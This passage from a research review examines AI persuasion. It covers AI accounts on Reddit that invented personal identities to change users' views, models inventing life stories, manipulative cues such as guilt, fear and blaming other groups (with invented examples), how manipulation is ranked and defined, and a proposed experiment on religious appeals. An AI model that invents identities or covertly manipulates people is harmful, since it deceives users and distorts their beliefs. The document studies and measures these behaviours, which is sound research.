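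Jaidka and Ahmed compare the AI accounts with human users of ChangeMyView, using results from earlier studies. Of the AI comments, 74.8% cited outside sources, 64.7% claimed authority from personal experience and 93.3% expressed disagreement. Most human comments made no claim to authority, and people agreed and disagreed about equally often. The comparison doesn't cover identity, so it doesn't show whether human users mention who they are more or less often than the AI accounts did. People who argue about policing or immigration may well bring up their own background, which the AI accounts don't have.

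The rate of identity claims measures how often the model made them, not whether they worked. The researchers in Zurich randomised the kind of reply, but not whether it contained a claim. If comments with an invented identity had earned deltas twice as often as the rest, the accounts might have invented identities mostly on personal subjects, where people were already readier to change their minds, or those comments might have had better arguments. The rate also partly reflects an AI judge's predictions of what would persuade, because a model wrote 16 candidate replies for each post and the judge picked the winner. AI judges have done poorly at predicting which replies persuade users of this forum.

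Researchers also can't tell from the released comments which models invented identities most, because the comments aren't labelled by model or reply type. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote the generic and personalised replies, and a specially trained version of GPT-4o wrote the community-aligned ones. Without labels, researchers can't check whether a model that had guessed a user's ethnicity was more likely to claim the same one, which would be the clearest sign that it was matching its identity to its audience.

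Models can invent a past even when they aren't told to persuade. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes a test in which users shared a personal experience and asked a model to respond in kind. The model made up a life story for itself on about 40% of turns, and on 22% when its only instruction was to be an assistant. Its inventions included pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood. The test invited such replies, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower.

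### Testing false claims with consent

A false claim of membership can mislead people about the group as well as about the speaker. Someone who reads a Black man's objections to Black Lives Matter learns a little about the range of opinion among Black people. If the man doesn't exist, that lesson is false, and the reader may still believe it after forgetting the argument. Researchers can correct it by debriefing participants, which means telling them afterwards what was untrue. On a public forum they can't debrief everyone, because they don't know who read the comments. Researchers should therefore test false claims of membership only on people who have agreed to take part and whom they can reach afterwards.

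Telling participants everything beforehand would change what the experiment measures. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded when a notice tells them that a chatbot has been instructed to change their opinion. As a workable compromise, Liu and colleagues had participants agree to a study of how people interact with AI on social issues, but didn't tell them that the two companies were fictitious. Afterwards, the researchers explained the experiment's aims and gave balanced arguments on both sides of the topic.

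*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether falsely claiming to be human changes how persuasive a chatbot is. The chatbot argued to recruited participants that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that state residents pay. It told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The estimated difference in persuasion was zero, with an interval of about 1.6 points either side on a 0–100 scale, while the conversations moved people by about nine points. A false claim to share someone's religion could still have a different effect, because being human isn't membership of a particular group and participants may not have believed the chatbot was human.

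A study with volunteers can also last longer than a single survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some of them used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia reviewed the study and found it exempt from full oversight. The participants were paid, so they may have behaved less naturally than Reddit users, but the study weakens the argument that testing covert persuasion outside a survey requires people who never signed up.

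Some questions about source identity can be studied without deception. If a Canadian donor approves the wording of the blood notice, one version can truthfully say that it comes from a Canadian and another can leave this out. Comparing them would show whether the notice is more persuasive when it is attributed to a fellow citizen, but not whether people would believe a model that invented a nationality.

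Before testing whether a speaker's invented nationality affects persuasion, researchers could ask participants to accept that some details in the study may be untrue. The invented speaker could be someone ordinary, such as a regular donor from the next town, rather than a survivor of rape. During the debriefing, researchers would tell each person exactly which claim was false, then ask for their attitude again. If people who had read the false claim still differed from those who had read the same notice without it, the debriefing would not have fully undone the claim's effect.

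## Model conversations that used empathy, fear or blame of other groups

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing moral emotion and group hostility in conversations with a model. In one, Britons who imagined being refugees became more supportive of refugees than those whose misconceptions a chatbot tried to correct. In the other, people changed their views more often when the model blamed other groups and less often when it used fear or guilt, but the researchers didn't randomise which conversations contained these appeals. Neither study tested an appeal to the listener's own religion or nation.

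### Four conversations about refugees

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the role-play, they played a refugee who had fled a war and arrived alone in a foreign country. The model described leaving home, crossing a border and being offered soup by a volunteer, and asked what they thought and felt at each point. In the empathy conversation, it invited them to consider refugees' feelings without any role-play. In the interview, it asked about their own beliefs and offered no facts. In the fact-correction conversation, it answered their misconceptions with accurate information.

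The control group chatted with the model about cats and dogs, and another group read a flyer of facts about refugees. The 554 participants in the UK and 250 in Kenya answered the same questions before and after the chat or flyer. The table shows how much more each group's answers rose than the control group's, in points out of 100.

| Conversation | UK: support for refugees | UK: policies | Kenya: support for refugees | Kenya: policies |
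|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-correction | +1.1 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) | +6.9 | +6.4 |
| Interview | +2.9 | +1.0 (not significant) | +5.5 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Empathy | +3.6 | +2.5 | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Role-play | +9.7 | +5.7 | +12.6 | +6.0 |

In the UK, role-play beat fact-correction by 8.7 points on support (interval 5.7 to 11.6) and by 4.5 points on policies such as paying for refugees' housing. In Kenya, its lead on support was 5.7 points, which was not significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and fact-correction did slightly better on policies. The empathy conversation never significantly beat fact-correction in either country. The study therefore shows an advantage over facts for imagining oneself as a refugee, on one measure and most clearly in the UK, but not for warm, emotional language.

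Participants became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations significantly changed how they saw refugees. The measure of these views combined six questions, including whether refugees take jobs and benefits, whether they are more to blame for crime than other groups, and how many people the country should grant asylum.

A third experiment, with another 554 people in the UK, tested whether the effects last. The researchers didn't measure attitudes to refugees beforehand, so participants had no earlier ratings to match or adjust. This made the estimates less precise, because the researchers could compare only groups, not each person's change. Straight after the conversation, the role-play group was 7.7 points more supportive than the control group, a significant difference. Two weeks later, the gap was 5.9 points on support (p = 0.118) and 9.6 points on policies (p = 0.070),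 and neither was significant.

The policy result would have been significant if role-play had been the only conversation tested. Testing four conversations made a chance result more likely, so the researchers used a stricter standard, which the result did not meet. They estimate that confirming the effect would take about 200 people in each of the two groups, roughly twice as many as they had. After two weeks, people who had done the role-play were only 1.6 points more supportive than people who had read the flyer, and 4.8 points more favourable to the policies. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

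### What the support score measured

The refugee support score is based on participants' ratings of how worried they were about the challenges refugees face, how responsible they felt for supporting them, and how much they try to understand people from other backgrounds. It probably also includes a question on how easily they could imagine themselves in a refugee's situation, because the published medians could come from averaging four whole-number answers but not from averaging three. The score has little to do with giving time or money.

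If so, the score partly measures whether people did the exercise. Someone who has spent twelve rounds imagining life as a refugee will probably say that such a life is easier to imagine. A 20-point rise on that question alone would add 5 points to the score, about half of the British effect. On the policy questions, which don't have this problem, role-play gained 5.7 points over the control group in the UK and 2.8 over the flyer (p = 0.055).

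Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Bashardoust and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since all their outcomes are self-reported. A participant who had described the fear of waiting at a border could easily guess which answer would sound kind, whereas the control group had talked about pets and had no such hint.

Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The kind answer to a question about refugees and crime is just as obvious, yet participants' answers to it hardly changed. The empathy conversation was also plainly sympathetic to refugees, yet it raised British support by only 3.6 points. Still, a real choice would be better evidence. For example, the researchers could have let participants give part of a bonus to a refugee charity.

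The study also provides little evidence about appeals to group membership, because no version told participants that being British, Kenyan or Christian was a reason to help. The researchers asked participants about their religion but not how much it mattered to them, and didn't report results by religion. Of the Kenyan participants, 91% were Christian, compared with 33% in the first British experiment, so an appeal to Christian duty might work very differently in the two countries.

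### Why facts did badly here

Facts were the best strategy in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that facts did poorly in the UK because of the topic. They argue that attitudes to refugees depend more on perceived threat, identity and who seems to deserve help than on factual beliefs, so correcting those beliefs changes little.

The Kenyan results count against this, because the same kind of conversation on the same topic raised support there by 6.9 points. Kenyans started out more favourable and had much more contact with refugees, which may have made them more open to the facts. But the Kenyan groups had only about 40 people each, so the gap between the two countries could also be due to chance.

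A better explanation for the British result is that the fact-correction conversation was a weak version of persuasion by facts. The researchers told the model to keep each reply to two or three sentences, to encourage reflection rather than debate, and to respond to whatever misconceptions the participant expressed. If the participant expressed none, the model had little to correct. Over six rounds it could write perhaps 18 sentences, some of them questions. In the earlier experiments, much stronger models given the information prompt made about 22 factual claims per conversation and openly argued for a position.

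Participants' own ratings are consistent with this. They scored the fact-correction conversation 48 out of 100 for making them think more deeply about its topic, the same as the chat about cats and dogs, while role-play scored 70. Fact-correction also barely changed the beliefs it targeted, as British participants' views on matters such as refugees and crime moved by less than half a point. The experiment therefore can't show how much changing those beliefs would have raised support.

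Role-play's lead also depended on the outcome measured. It was largest for feelings of worry and responsibility. Facts can show that a housing programme works, but they can't so easily make someone feel responsible for a stranger. For policies, which are closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the lead was half as large in the UK and absent in Kenya.

Straight after the conversation, support was between 5 and 9 points higher with role-play than with fact-correction in all three experiments, though the lead was significant in only one because the samples were small. The role-play's length could explain some of the lead, since it had twelve rounds and the others had six. The effect on support remained after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, but they could do this only in Kenya because a server fault had lost some of the British logs. The adjustment also can't fully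 separate the role-play's length from its content, because the role-play was longer by design.

Persuasion may also depend on whether the model or the participant does the imagining. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to tell vivid stories, the models persuaded no better than with the basic prompt. In the refugee role-play, the participants supplied the thoughts and feelings. People may be more moved by reasons they produce themselves, although the interview relied on the same idea and had a much smaller effect.

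Facts have changed beliefs about a group in at least one other case. In a 2025 report for the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, Rabb and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. Bashardoust and colleagues drew on this work when designing their own fact-correction conversation. Evidence can contradict the claim that Jews secretly control a government, but it can't contradict a statement like "I am not responsible for refugees". This supports the view that facts work best when the outcome is a factual belief, even one tied to hostility towards a group.

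### Eight manipulative cues

In experiments for Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to change people's views on public policy, investments or food supplements. They compared a version told to use manipulative cues with one that had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. They counted uses of eight cues from earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues. The invented examples below show what each cue might look like in an appeal for blood donors.

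| Cue | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | A patient will suffer tonight because you stayed at home. |
| Appeal to fear | Next time it could be your child, and there will be no blood left. |
| Othering and maligning | Those people across the river take our blood and never give any. |
| Doubt about one's environment | You can't trust what the papers say about the hospital's supplies. |
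| Doubt about one's own perception | You only think you feel too ill to donate. |
| False promise | Give today and your family will never have to wait for treatment. |
| Pressure to conform | Everyone else in your street has given. |
| False urgency or scarcity | This is your last chance to donate (when it isn't). |

The religious and national blood notices probably contain none of these cues. "Looking after one another is part of being Canadian" contains no blame or threat, though a strict coder might call it pressure to conform. The "shameful" notice is close to an appeal to guilt. A model could therefore appeal to religion or nation in every reply and still score near zero.

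The researchers used a language model to find the cues and checked it against 5,401 judgements that crowd workers, experts and members of the team made about individual cues in 499 replies. Those replies were about public policy, so the researchers counted cues only in that domain. Cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Fear, guilt and hostile talk about other groups were the most common cues in both.

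The rates were higher in both versions when a program played the participant. Audits with simulated users, such as the one by Poungpeth and colleagues, may therefore overstate how often a model uses these tactics with real people.

Telling the model to manipulate made no detectable difference to persuasion in public policy, but it did on one measure in each of the other domains. The manipulative version strengthened more people's existing preferences in finance and reversed more people's preferences in health. The two versions also differed in whether they told the model to be truthful, so the manipulative version's advantage could have come from false claims about funds and supplements. The source of the advantage is hard to determine without cue counts for these domains.

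The researchers also scored belief change in a way that misses some persuasion. For people who started on the opposite side from the model, a belief counted as changed only if it crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 10 to 45 didn't. An appeal that softened strong opponents without winning them over would appear to have failed.

### Does blaming other groups persuade?

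Akbulut and colleagues then compared conversations that contained a given cue with those that didn't. Participants changed their beliefs more often when the model blamed or insulted other groups, or cast doubt on the person's surroundings, and less often when it used fear or guilt. None of the cues was significantly associated with whether participants acted, by signing a petition or donating part of a bonus to a campaign group.

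The researchers randomised the model's instructions but not the cues, and the model's use of each cue depended partly on what the person had said. The results therefore can't establish that hostility persuades or that guilt backfires, though the pattern resembles the sharing data, in which posts that mentioned political opponents spread furthest.

Suppose guilt has no effect at all, and the model uses it mostly on people who resist. There are 100 open-minded participants, half of whom will change their view whatever the model says, and 100 stubborn ones, a tenth of whom will. The model tries guilt on 20 of the open-minded people and 60 of the stubborn ones:

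| Conversation | Open-minded people | Stubborn people | Changed their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| With guilt | 20 | 60 | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Without guilt | 80 | 40 | 44 of 120 (37%) |

Guilt seems to cut the model's success almost by half, although it had no effect. The same process could make blame look effective. If a participant complains about the rich and the model joins in, they may already have been close to agreeing.

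The subject of the conversation could also produce the pattern. British participants discussed private-school tax breaks, high-speed rail or police use of facial recognition. It is easier to blame a group when discussing the tax breaks, which benefit a wealthy minority, than when discussing a railway. If people's views on school taxes are also easier to change, blame will correlate with belief change even if it persuades nobody. Differences between countries could have a similar effect, since participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

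Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 correlations, although the researchers left out the rarest cues. At the usual 5% significance level, we would expect one or two of 32 to be significant even if no cue was related to any outcome.

The correlations are consistent with the cues cancelling one another out in public policy. Testing this would require three separate groups of participants. The model would make the same arguments to each group, but it would be allowed to blame others with the first, use guilt with the second and do neither with the third.

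Such a test would still not directly measure appeals to the reader's own group. A message like "Those people across the river never give" might work by making readers angry at outsiders or by making them feel closer to their neighbours. An appeal to being Canadian would share only the second effect.

### One score for manipulation

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding examined whether a single test can show how manipulative a model is. They put six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to tasks that a model carries out as an agent. They varied whether the instructions demanded honesty or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was.

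They then ranked the models in each of the six settings by how often each one manipulated, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two settings put the models in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The average across the fifteen pairs of settings was 0.055. Any single comparison is very noisy with only six models, but averaging over fifteen pairs reduces the noise. If the rankings were unrelated, the average would typically fall within about 0.12 of zero, as it did. If some models had a much stronger general tendency to manipulate than others, the average should have been much higher.

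The causes also differed between settings. Instructions and incentives mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it was going to do, while task difficulty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. The researchers found this pattern in five settings and confirmed it in the sixth.

Manipulation in these settings mostly meant misleading someone, which is different from appealing to their religion. But if rankings don't carry over from one kind of deception to another, they are unlikely to carry over from deception to identity appeals. A model that rarely bluffs in negotiations might still tell devout users what their faith requires of them. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that how effective manipulation was in finance didn't predict how effective it was in health or public policy. Anyone who wants to know how often a model appeals to religion or nation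 will have to measure it directly, on the subjects where it matters.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

Whether anyone has to measure this kind of persuasion depends partly on definitions. Several companies now assess harmful manipulation before or when they release a model. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tracks, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it among four main risk domains. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, classes it as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers it, as a capability that people could use for good or ill.

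The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, also covers harmful manipulation. This is one of four risks that developers who follow the code must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The definitions differ in what they require:

| Source | What makes influence harmful manipulation |
|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | It deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whether or not it succeeds |
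| Google DeepMind's framework | Someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm |
| EU code of practice | It strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |

None of the definitions mentions identity appeals by name. Under the first definition, the national blood notice is not manipulation, because it gives its reason openly. It would become manipulation if the model invented a religious ruling or falsely claimed to share the reader's faith. The definition concerns how the influence works, so it covers even a failed attempt on a single person.

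The EU code is broader in that it covers persuasion as well as deception, so a truthful appeal isn't automatically exempt. It also mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics", which in European law include religion and ethnic origin. It is narrower in that it is concerned with influence on a large scale or on people with great power. If a campaign used a model to find two million devout voters and told each of them that their faith required them to oppose a bill, the size of the audience and the targeting by religion would both fit the code's description. The wording doesn't settle whether such a campaign distorts beliefs or merely gives believers a reason they care about.

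The AI Act itself sets a higher threshold. Akbulut and colleagues summarise it as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Most appeals to religion or nation would fall well short of that.

Companies that signed the code are still working out how to apply it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that their taskforce spent part of its third meeting discussing how to identify scenarios where harmful manipulation might occur. The code also expects the companies to prompt a model as skilfully as someone trying to misuse it would. For identity appeals, that means telling the model to use the listener's religion or nation and measuring the result, as well as counting how often it makes such appeals without being told to.

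Contrasting facts with emotion isn't enough to decide which appeals belong in such tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the study by Akbulut and colleagues, contrasts using facts to help people choose well with exploiting emotional weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The refugee role-play fits neither description. It relied on emotion and offered almost no facts, but participants knew they were talking to an AI, and nobody tricked them into anything harmful. Many religious and patriotic appeals also fit neither description.

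The experiments behind these definitions also did not cover the subjects where such appeals are most likely. Participants in the Google DeepMind studies discussed farm subsidies, investment funds and sleep supplements, which few people treat as matters of faith. King writes that the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in conversations about "deeply held personal beliefs", where people might be easier to influence.

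## A test that separates the identity appeal from the argument

To measure what a religious or national appeal adds to an argument, researchers have to vary the appeal and the facts independently, and show every combination to people inside and outside the group. This method is about a century old, and an experiment with Australian blood donors came close to using it. Researchers need about 1,800 readers to detect an average effect of 2 points from the appeal. They need about 7,000 to detect whether that effect differs by 2 points between a notice with many facts and one with few.

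### Varying two things at once

In a *factorial experiment*, researchers randomly assign each participant to one combination of two or more factors. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to farm trials and to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who argued that testing one factor at a time cannot show how factors work together.

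The design needs fewer participants than two separate trials because each person counts towards both comparisons. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial in which 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks received aspirin, streptokinase, both drugs or neither. Comparing everyone who had aspirin with everyone who didn't gave the effect of aspirin, and comparing the same people by whether they had streptokinase gave the effect of that drug. The trial's researchers assumed that the two benefits add together. The effects of an identity appeal and an argument may not, since the appeal could make readers examine the facts more closely or stop them reading.

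Researchers already use factorial designs to study persuasive models. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues that crossed four descriptions of a message's author with two kinds of argument, stories and statistics.

The closest precedent for the blood notices is *Warming up cool cooperators* (Ferguson, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), which did not involve a language model. The study randomly assigned 5,821 first-time donors to one of four messages or to no message. Two messages described the good feeling that comes from giving, and the other two also described the benefit to patients. One message in each pair included a line about the reader's identity as a donor ("that's when you became a blood donor"). The table shows how many donors gave again.

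| Message | Had booked another appointment | Had not booked | All donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 37.3% | 47.8% |
| Good feeling | 68.2% | 37.0% | 48.5% |
| Good feeling, with identity line | 60.6% | 42.7% | 49.5% |
| Good feeling and benefit to patients | 61.6% | 39.7% | 48.5% |
| Good feeling and benefit to patients, with identity line | 61.0% | 39.6% | 47.8% |

Adding the identity line to the simpler message raised the return rate by 5.7 percentage points among donors who had not booked and lowered it by 7.6 points among those who had. Adding it to the longer message made almost no difference to either group. Averaged over everyone, the line's effect was about a tenth of a point. Ferguson and colleagues had predicted that identity would help only donors who hadn't booked, so the gain in that group is less likely to be chance. But they had also wrongly expected the longer message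 with the identity line to do best.

The simpler message with the identity line later went to all first-time donors in Australia. Among those who had not booked, the return rate rose from 21.5% to 30.6%. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the share of donors who booked fell from 45% to 34% over the same period. The group that had not booked therefore probably included some people who would once have booked, and they raised its return rate. Across all donors, the return rate rose by only about 2 percentage points.

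A test of religious appeals can reuse this experiment's crossed factors and real donations. It would also need to vary the number of facts, include an audience outside the group, and add a plain version that gives the same moral reason without the religion.

### Four notices and two audiences

Suppose the Canadian hospital shows its notices to Christians and to people of other faiths or none. Every notice has the same opening, one of two middles and one of two endings:

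| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening | The hospital has two days' supply of type O blood left. Giving takes about an hour, and the centre is open until eight tonight. |
| Middle, few facts | You may have thought about giving before and put it off. If so, today could be a good day to think about it again. |
| Middle, many facts | Nurses use a new needle for every donor. Red cells keep for 42 days at most. One donation can help more than one patient. |
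| Ending, no appeal | Helping your neighbour is part of a good life, so please come and give. |
| Ending, identity appeal | Helping your neighbour is part of being a Christian, so please come and give. |

Both middles are 24 words long, and both endings are 14. Both endings give a moral reason because, at the Indonesian bank, a secular sentence about injustice worked about as well as the Prophet's saying.

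The test needs more than three extra facts. In the British experiments of 2025, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change. If that figure for conversations also holds for notices, three extra claims would add only about one point, and seven would add about two. The longer version should therefore make about ten checkable claims to the shorter version's three, and the filler should be lengthened to match.

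With only one set of notices, a single clumsy phrase could decide the result, so researchers should prepare perhaps twenty sets, each with all four versions, and assign readers to sets at random. To test a model, they would have it write the sets from a fixed list of true facts, and they would reject any notice that adds a claim. Tests using conversations can come later. Conversations are closer to how people use chatbots, but in them a model may drop facts to make room for an appeal, as models did when Hackenburg and colleagues told them to use moral reframing.

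Earlier experiments show that adding an identity cue can accidentally change other things about a message. *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* reports a study of 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians, who all saw much the same biography, video and essay about COVID-19 vaccines. Some saw versions that also presented medical experts as Christians, which raised their intention to get vaccinated. But this cue concerned the source's identity, and it added information by including statistics about the faith of medical experts.

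*Assessment of the Effectiveness of Identity-Based Public Health Announcements* tested announcements of about 100 words that differed in one sentence and in their named source. A Christian version, for example, supposedly came from the Chaplain of the US Senate. Because the sentence and the source changed together, the study can't separate the effect of the appeal from the effect of the speaker. The researchers also gave people the appeal that fitted the identity they held more strongly, so nobody was deliberately given a mismatched one.

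Researchers can randomise which notice a reader sees, but not the reader's religion. If the Christian ending works better on Christians, they may be responding to the name of their group, or they may respond more to religious language of any kind. To help tell these apart, researchers could add a version that ends "part of being a Muslim" and give each Christian and Muslim reader an equal chance of seeing either ending.

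### What each coefficient means

Readers rate their agreement with "I would give blood this month" from 0 to 100, before and after they see the notice. The researchers then fit a regression:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × facts + b₂ × appeal + b₃ × (facts × appeal) + b₄ × match + b₅ × (appeal × match) + b₆ × prior attitude + error

*Facts* is 1 for the notice with many facts and 0 for the one with few. *Appeal* is 1 if the notice has the Christian ending, and *match* is 1 if the reader is Christian. The error is everything else that makes readers' answers differ. The values in the table are invented.

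| Coefficient | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | What the extra facts add when there is no appeal | +2 |
| b₂ | What the appeal adds to a notice with few facts, for readers who are not Christians | −1 |
| b₃ | How much more the appeal adds when there are many facts | +1 |
| b₄ | How much higher Christians end up than other readers with the same prior attitude, when there is no appeal | +0.5 |
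| b₅ | How much more the appeal adds for Christians than for others | +3 |
| b₆ | How much higher people end up for each point higher they began | +0.8 |

The remaining number, b₀, only sets the starting level. With these values, the appeal raises Christians' willingness by 2 points when there are few facts (−1 + 3) and by 3 points when there are many (−1 + 1 + 3). Among other readers, it lowers willingness by 1 point when there are few facts and has no effect when there are many. The formula assumes that facts help both audiences equally. Researchers can check this assumption by adding a facts × match term.

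For Christians, the appeal's *main effect* is 2.5 points, the average of 2 and 3. Statisticians define the interaction in two ways. Frank Yates, whose definitions Walwyn and colleagues set out, defined it as half the difference between the two effects, or 0.5. The regression's b₃ is the whole difference, 1. Anyone comparing studies has to know which definition each one used, because the same result is twice as large under the second.

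Measuring prior attitude makes the estimates more precise. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's ratings before and after the message correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for the earlier rating then leaves a residual standard deviation of 15 points (25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15). Measuring past behaviour may help too. *Communicating the move to individualized donor selection policy*, a British study of messages about blood donation, sorted people beforehand into non-donors, lapsed donors and current donors.

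The statement also has to leave room for agreement to rise. If most readers already rate their agreement at 95 out of 100 after seeing many facts, the appeal cannot add much, and b₃ will be negative for that reason alone. Researchers can use a pilot survey to find a statement with average agreement near 50.

### How many readers the test needs

For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is:

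n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / effect²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With a spread of 15 points and an effect of 2, n is 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 4, or about 880 people per group. Testing the appeal's average effect therefore takes about 1,760 people, and the same sample can be used to test the facts. If researchers didn't measure prior attitude and the spread stayed at 25 points, they would need about 2,450 people per group.

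An interaction takes more people to detect because its estimate combines the errors of four averages. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of this estimate as the sum of the four groups' variances, each divided by the number of people in that group. Detecting a 2-point interaction therefore takes 4 × 7.84 × 225 / 4, or about 1,760, people in each group, which is about 7,040 in all.

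| Question, for a difference of 2 points | People needed |
|---|---|
| Does the appeal work on average? | 1,760 |
| Does it work on Christians? | 1,760 Christians |
| Does it work better on Christians than on others? | 7,040 |
| Does it add more to many facts than to few? | 7,040 |
| Does the answer to the previous question differ between Christians and others? | 28,200 |

A single sample of 7,040 people is enough to answer the first four questions if half of them are Christians. The fifth is too expensive to be a main aim. To report how much each notice changes attitudes, researchers also need a control group in each audience of about 880 people who read something unrelated, which brings the total to 8,800. This is large but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues had 6,923 people in their 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders.

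These sample sizes assume one test at a time, and guarding against chance results across several tests takes more people. In an example from *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (2025), a stricter standard covering all the effects together raised the required sample size from 720 to 1,056. Researchers should therefore name one or two main questions before they collect data.

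### Checking what the notices vary

Before readers see the notices, two people should independently count the words and factual claims in each one and check that the claims are true. Readers can't be relied on to notice false claims. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

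The notices should also be equally urgent. If a longer list of facts makes the shortage sound worse, the test will not separate the effect of adding facts from the effect of greater urgency. *Life or Death Decisions* (Chou and Murnighan, 2013) reports a field experiment with the Red Cross that varied the urgency of a call for blood and whether it described donating as preventing deaths or saving lives.

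A separate group of people who don't know the purpose of the test should rate argument quality. Some would see the notices without the last sentence, and others would see the whole text. Without the last sentence, the appeal and no-appeal versions should get the same ratings. If Christian raters find the whole notice better argued when it has the Christian ending, they are treating the appeal as a reason, which is worth reporting as a separate result.

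Researchers also need to know whether readers noticed the appeal, which they can check by asking, after all the other questions, which groups, if any, the notice mentioned. They should keep readers who missed the appeal in the main analysis. People who notice a religious sentence may be more religious than those who don't, so dropping the others would undo the random assignment.

How strongly people identify with a group is harder to measure without affecting the result. Asking someone how much being a Christian matters to them may remind them of their faith just before they read the plain notice. *When Ingroups Aren’t “In”*, a study of religious favouritism in charitable giving, varied whether people answered the identity questions before or after the donation task, to see whether the order mattered. A simpler safeguard is to ask the identity questions a week earlier, among questions on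 other subjects.

### From agreement to action

The test should measure five outcomes:

| Outcome | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Agreement with "I would give blood this month", 0–100 | Before and straight after the notice |
| Real act | Booking an appointment and keeping it | From the same day, using the blood service's records |
| Sharing | Willingness to pass the notice on | After the offer to book |
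| Warmth | Feelings towards Christians, Muslims and people with no religion, 0–100 | After the sharing question |
| Persistence | The attitude question again | One month later |

Attitude change is a poor substitute for measuring action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear weapons. In two experiments with 17,950 responses, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

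These correlations are based on 15 conditions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. The ranking of strategies in the second experiment is more informative. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies.

The researchers also tested *identity labelling*, in which the model encouraged participants to see themselves as people who act on their values. This strategy got more signatures than giving information about the issue, though the differences between strategies were small. It appealed to personal self-image rather than group membership, so it only loosely resembles a religious appeal.

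The gains in signing came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while the gains in attitude came mainly from people who didn't. A blood service should therefore report bookings separately for readers who were already willing to give. If about 10% of readers book, a sample of 7,040 people is enough to detect a rise of about 2 percentage points from the appeal. The same sample can detect an interaction between the appeal and the facts if it is at least about 4 points. Readers must also live near a donation centre and be eligible to give, which may make recruitment the hardest part of the test.

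Persistence is difficult to measure when the initial effect is small. In the British experiments of 2025, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, so a 2-point effect would shrink to about 0.8. If two-thirds of the readers came back, the test could not detect an effect smaller than about 1.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues started with larger effects. When they contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

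Asking participants whether giving blood is a matter of right and wrong would also show whether the appeal hardens their attitudes as well as changing them.

### Why one score is not enough

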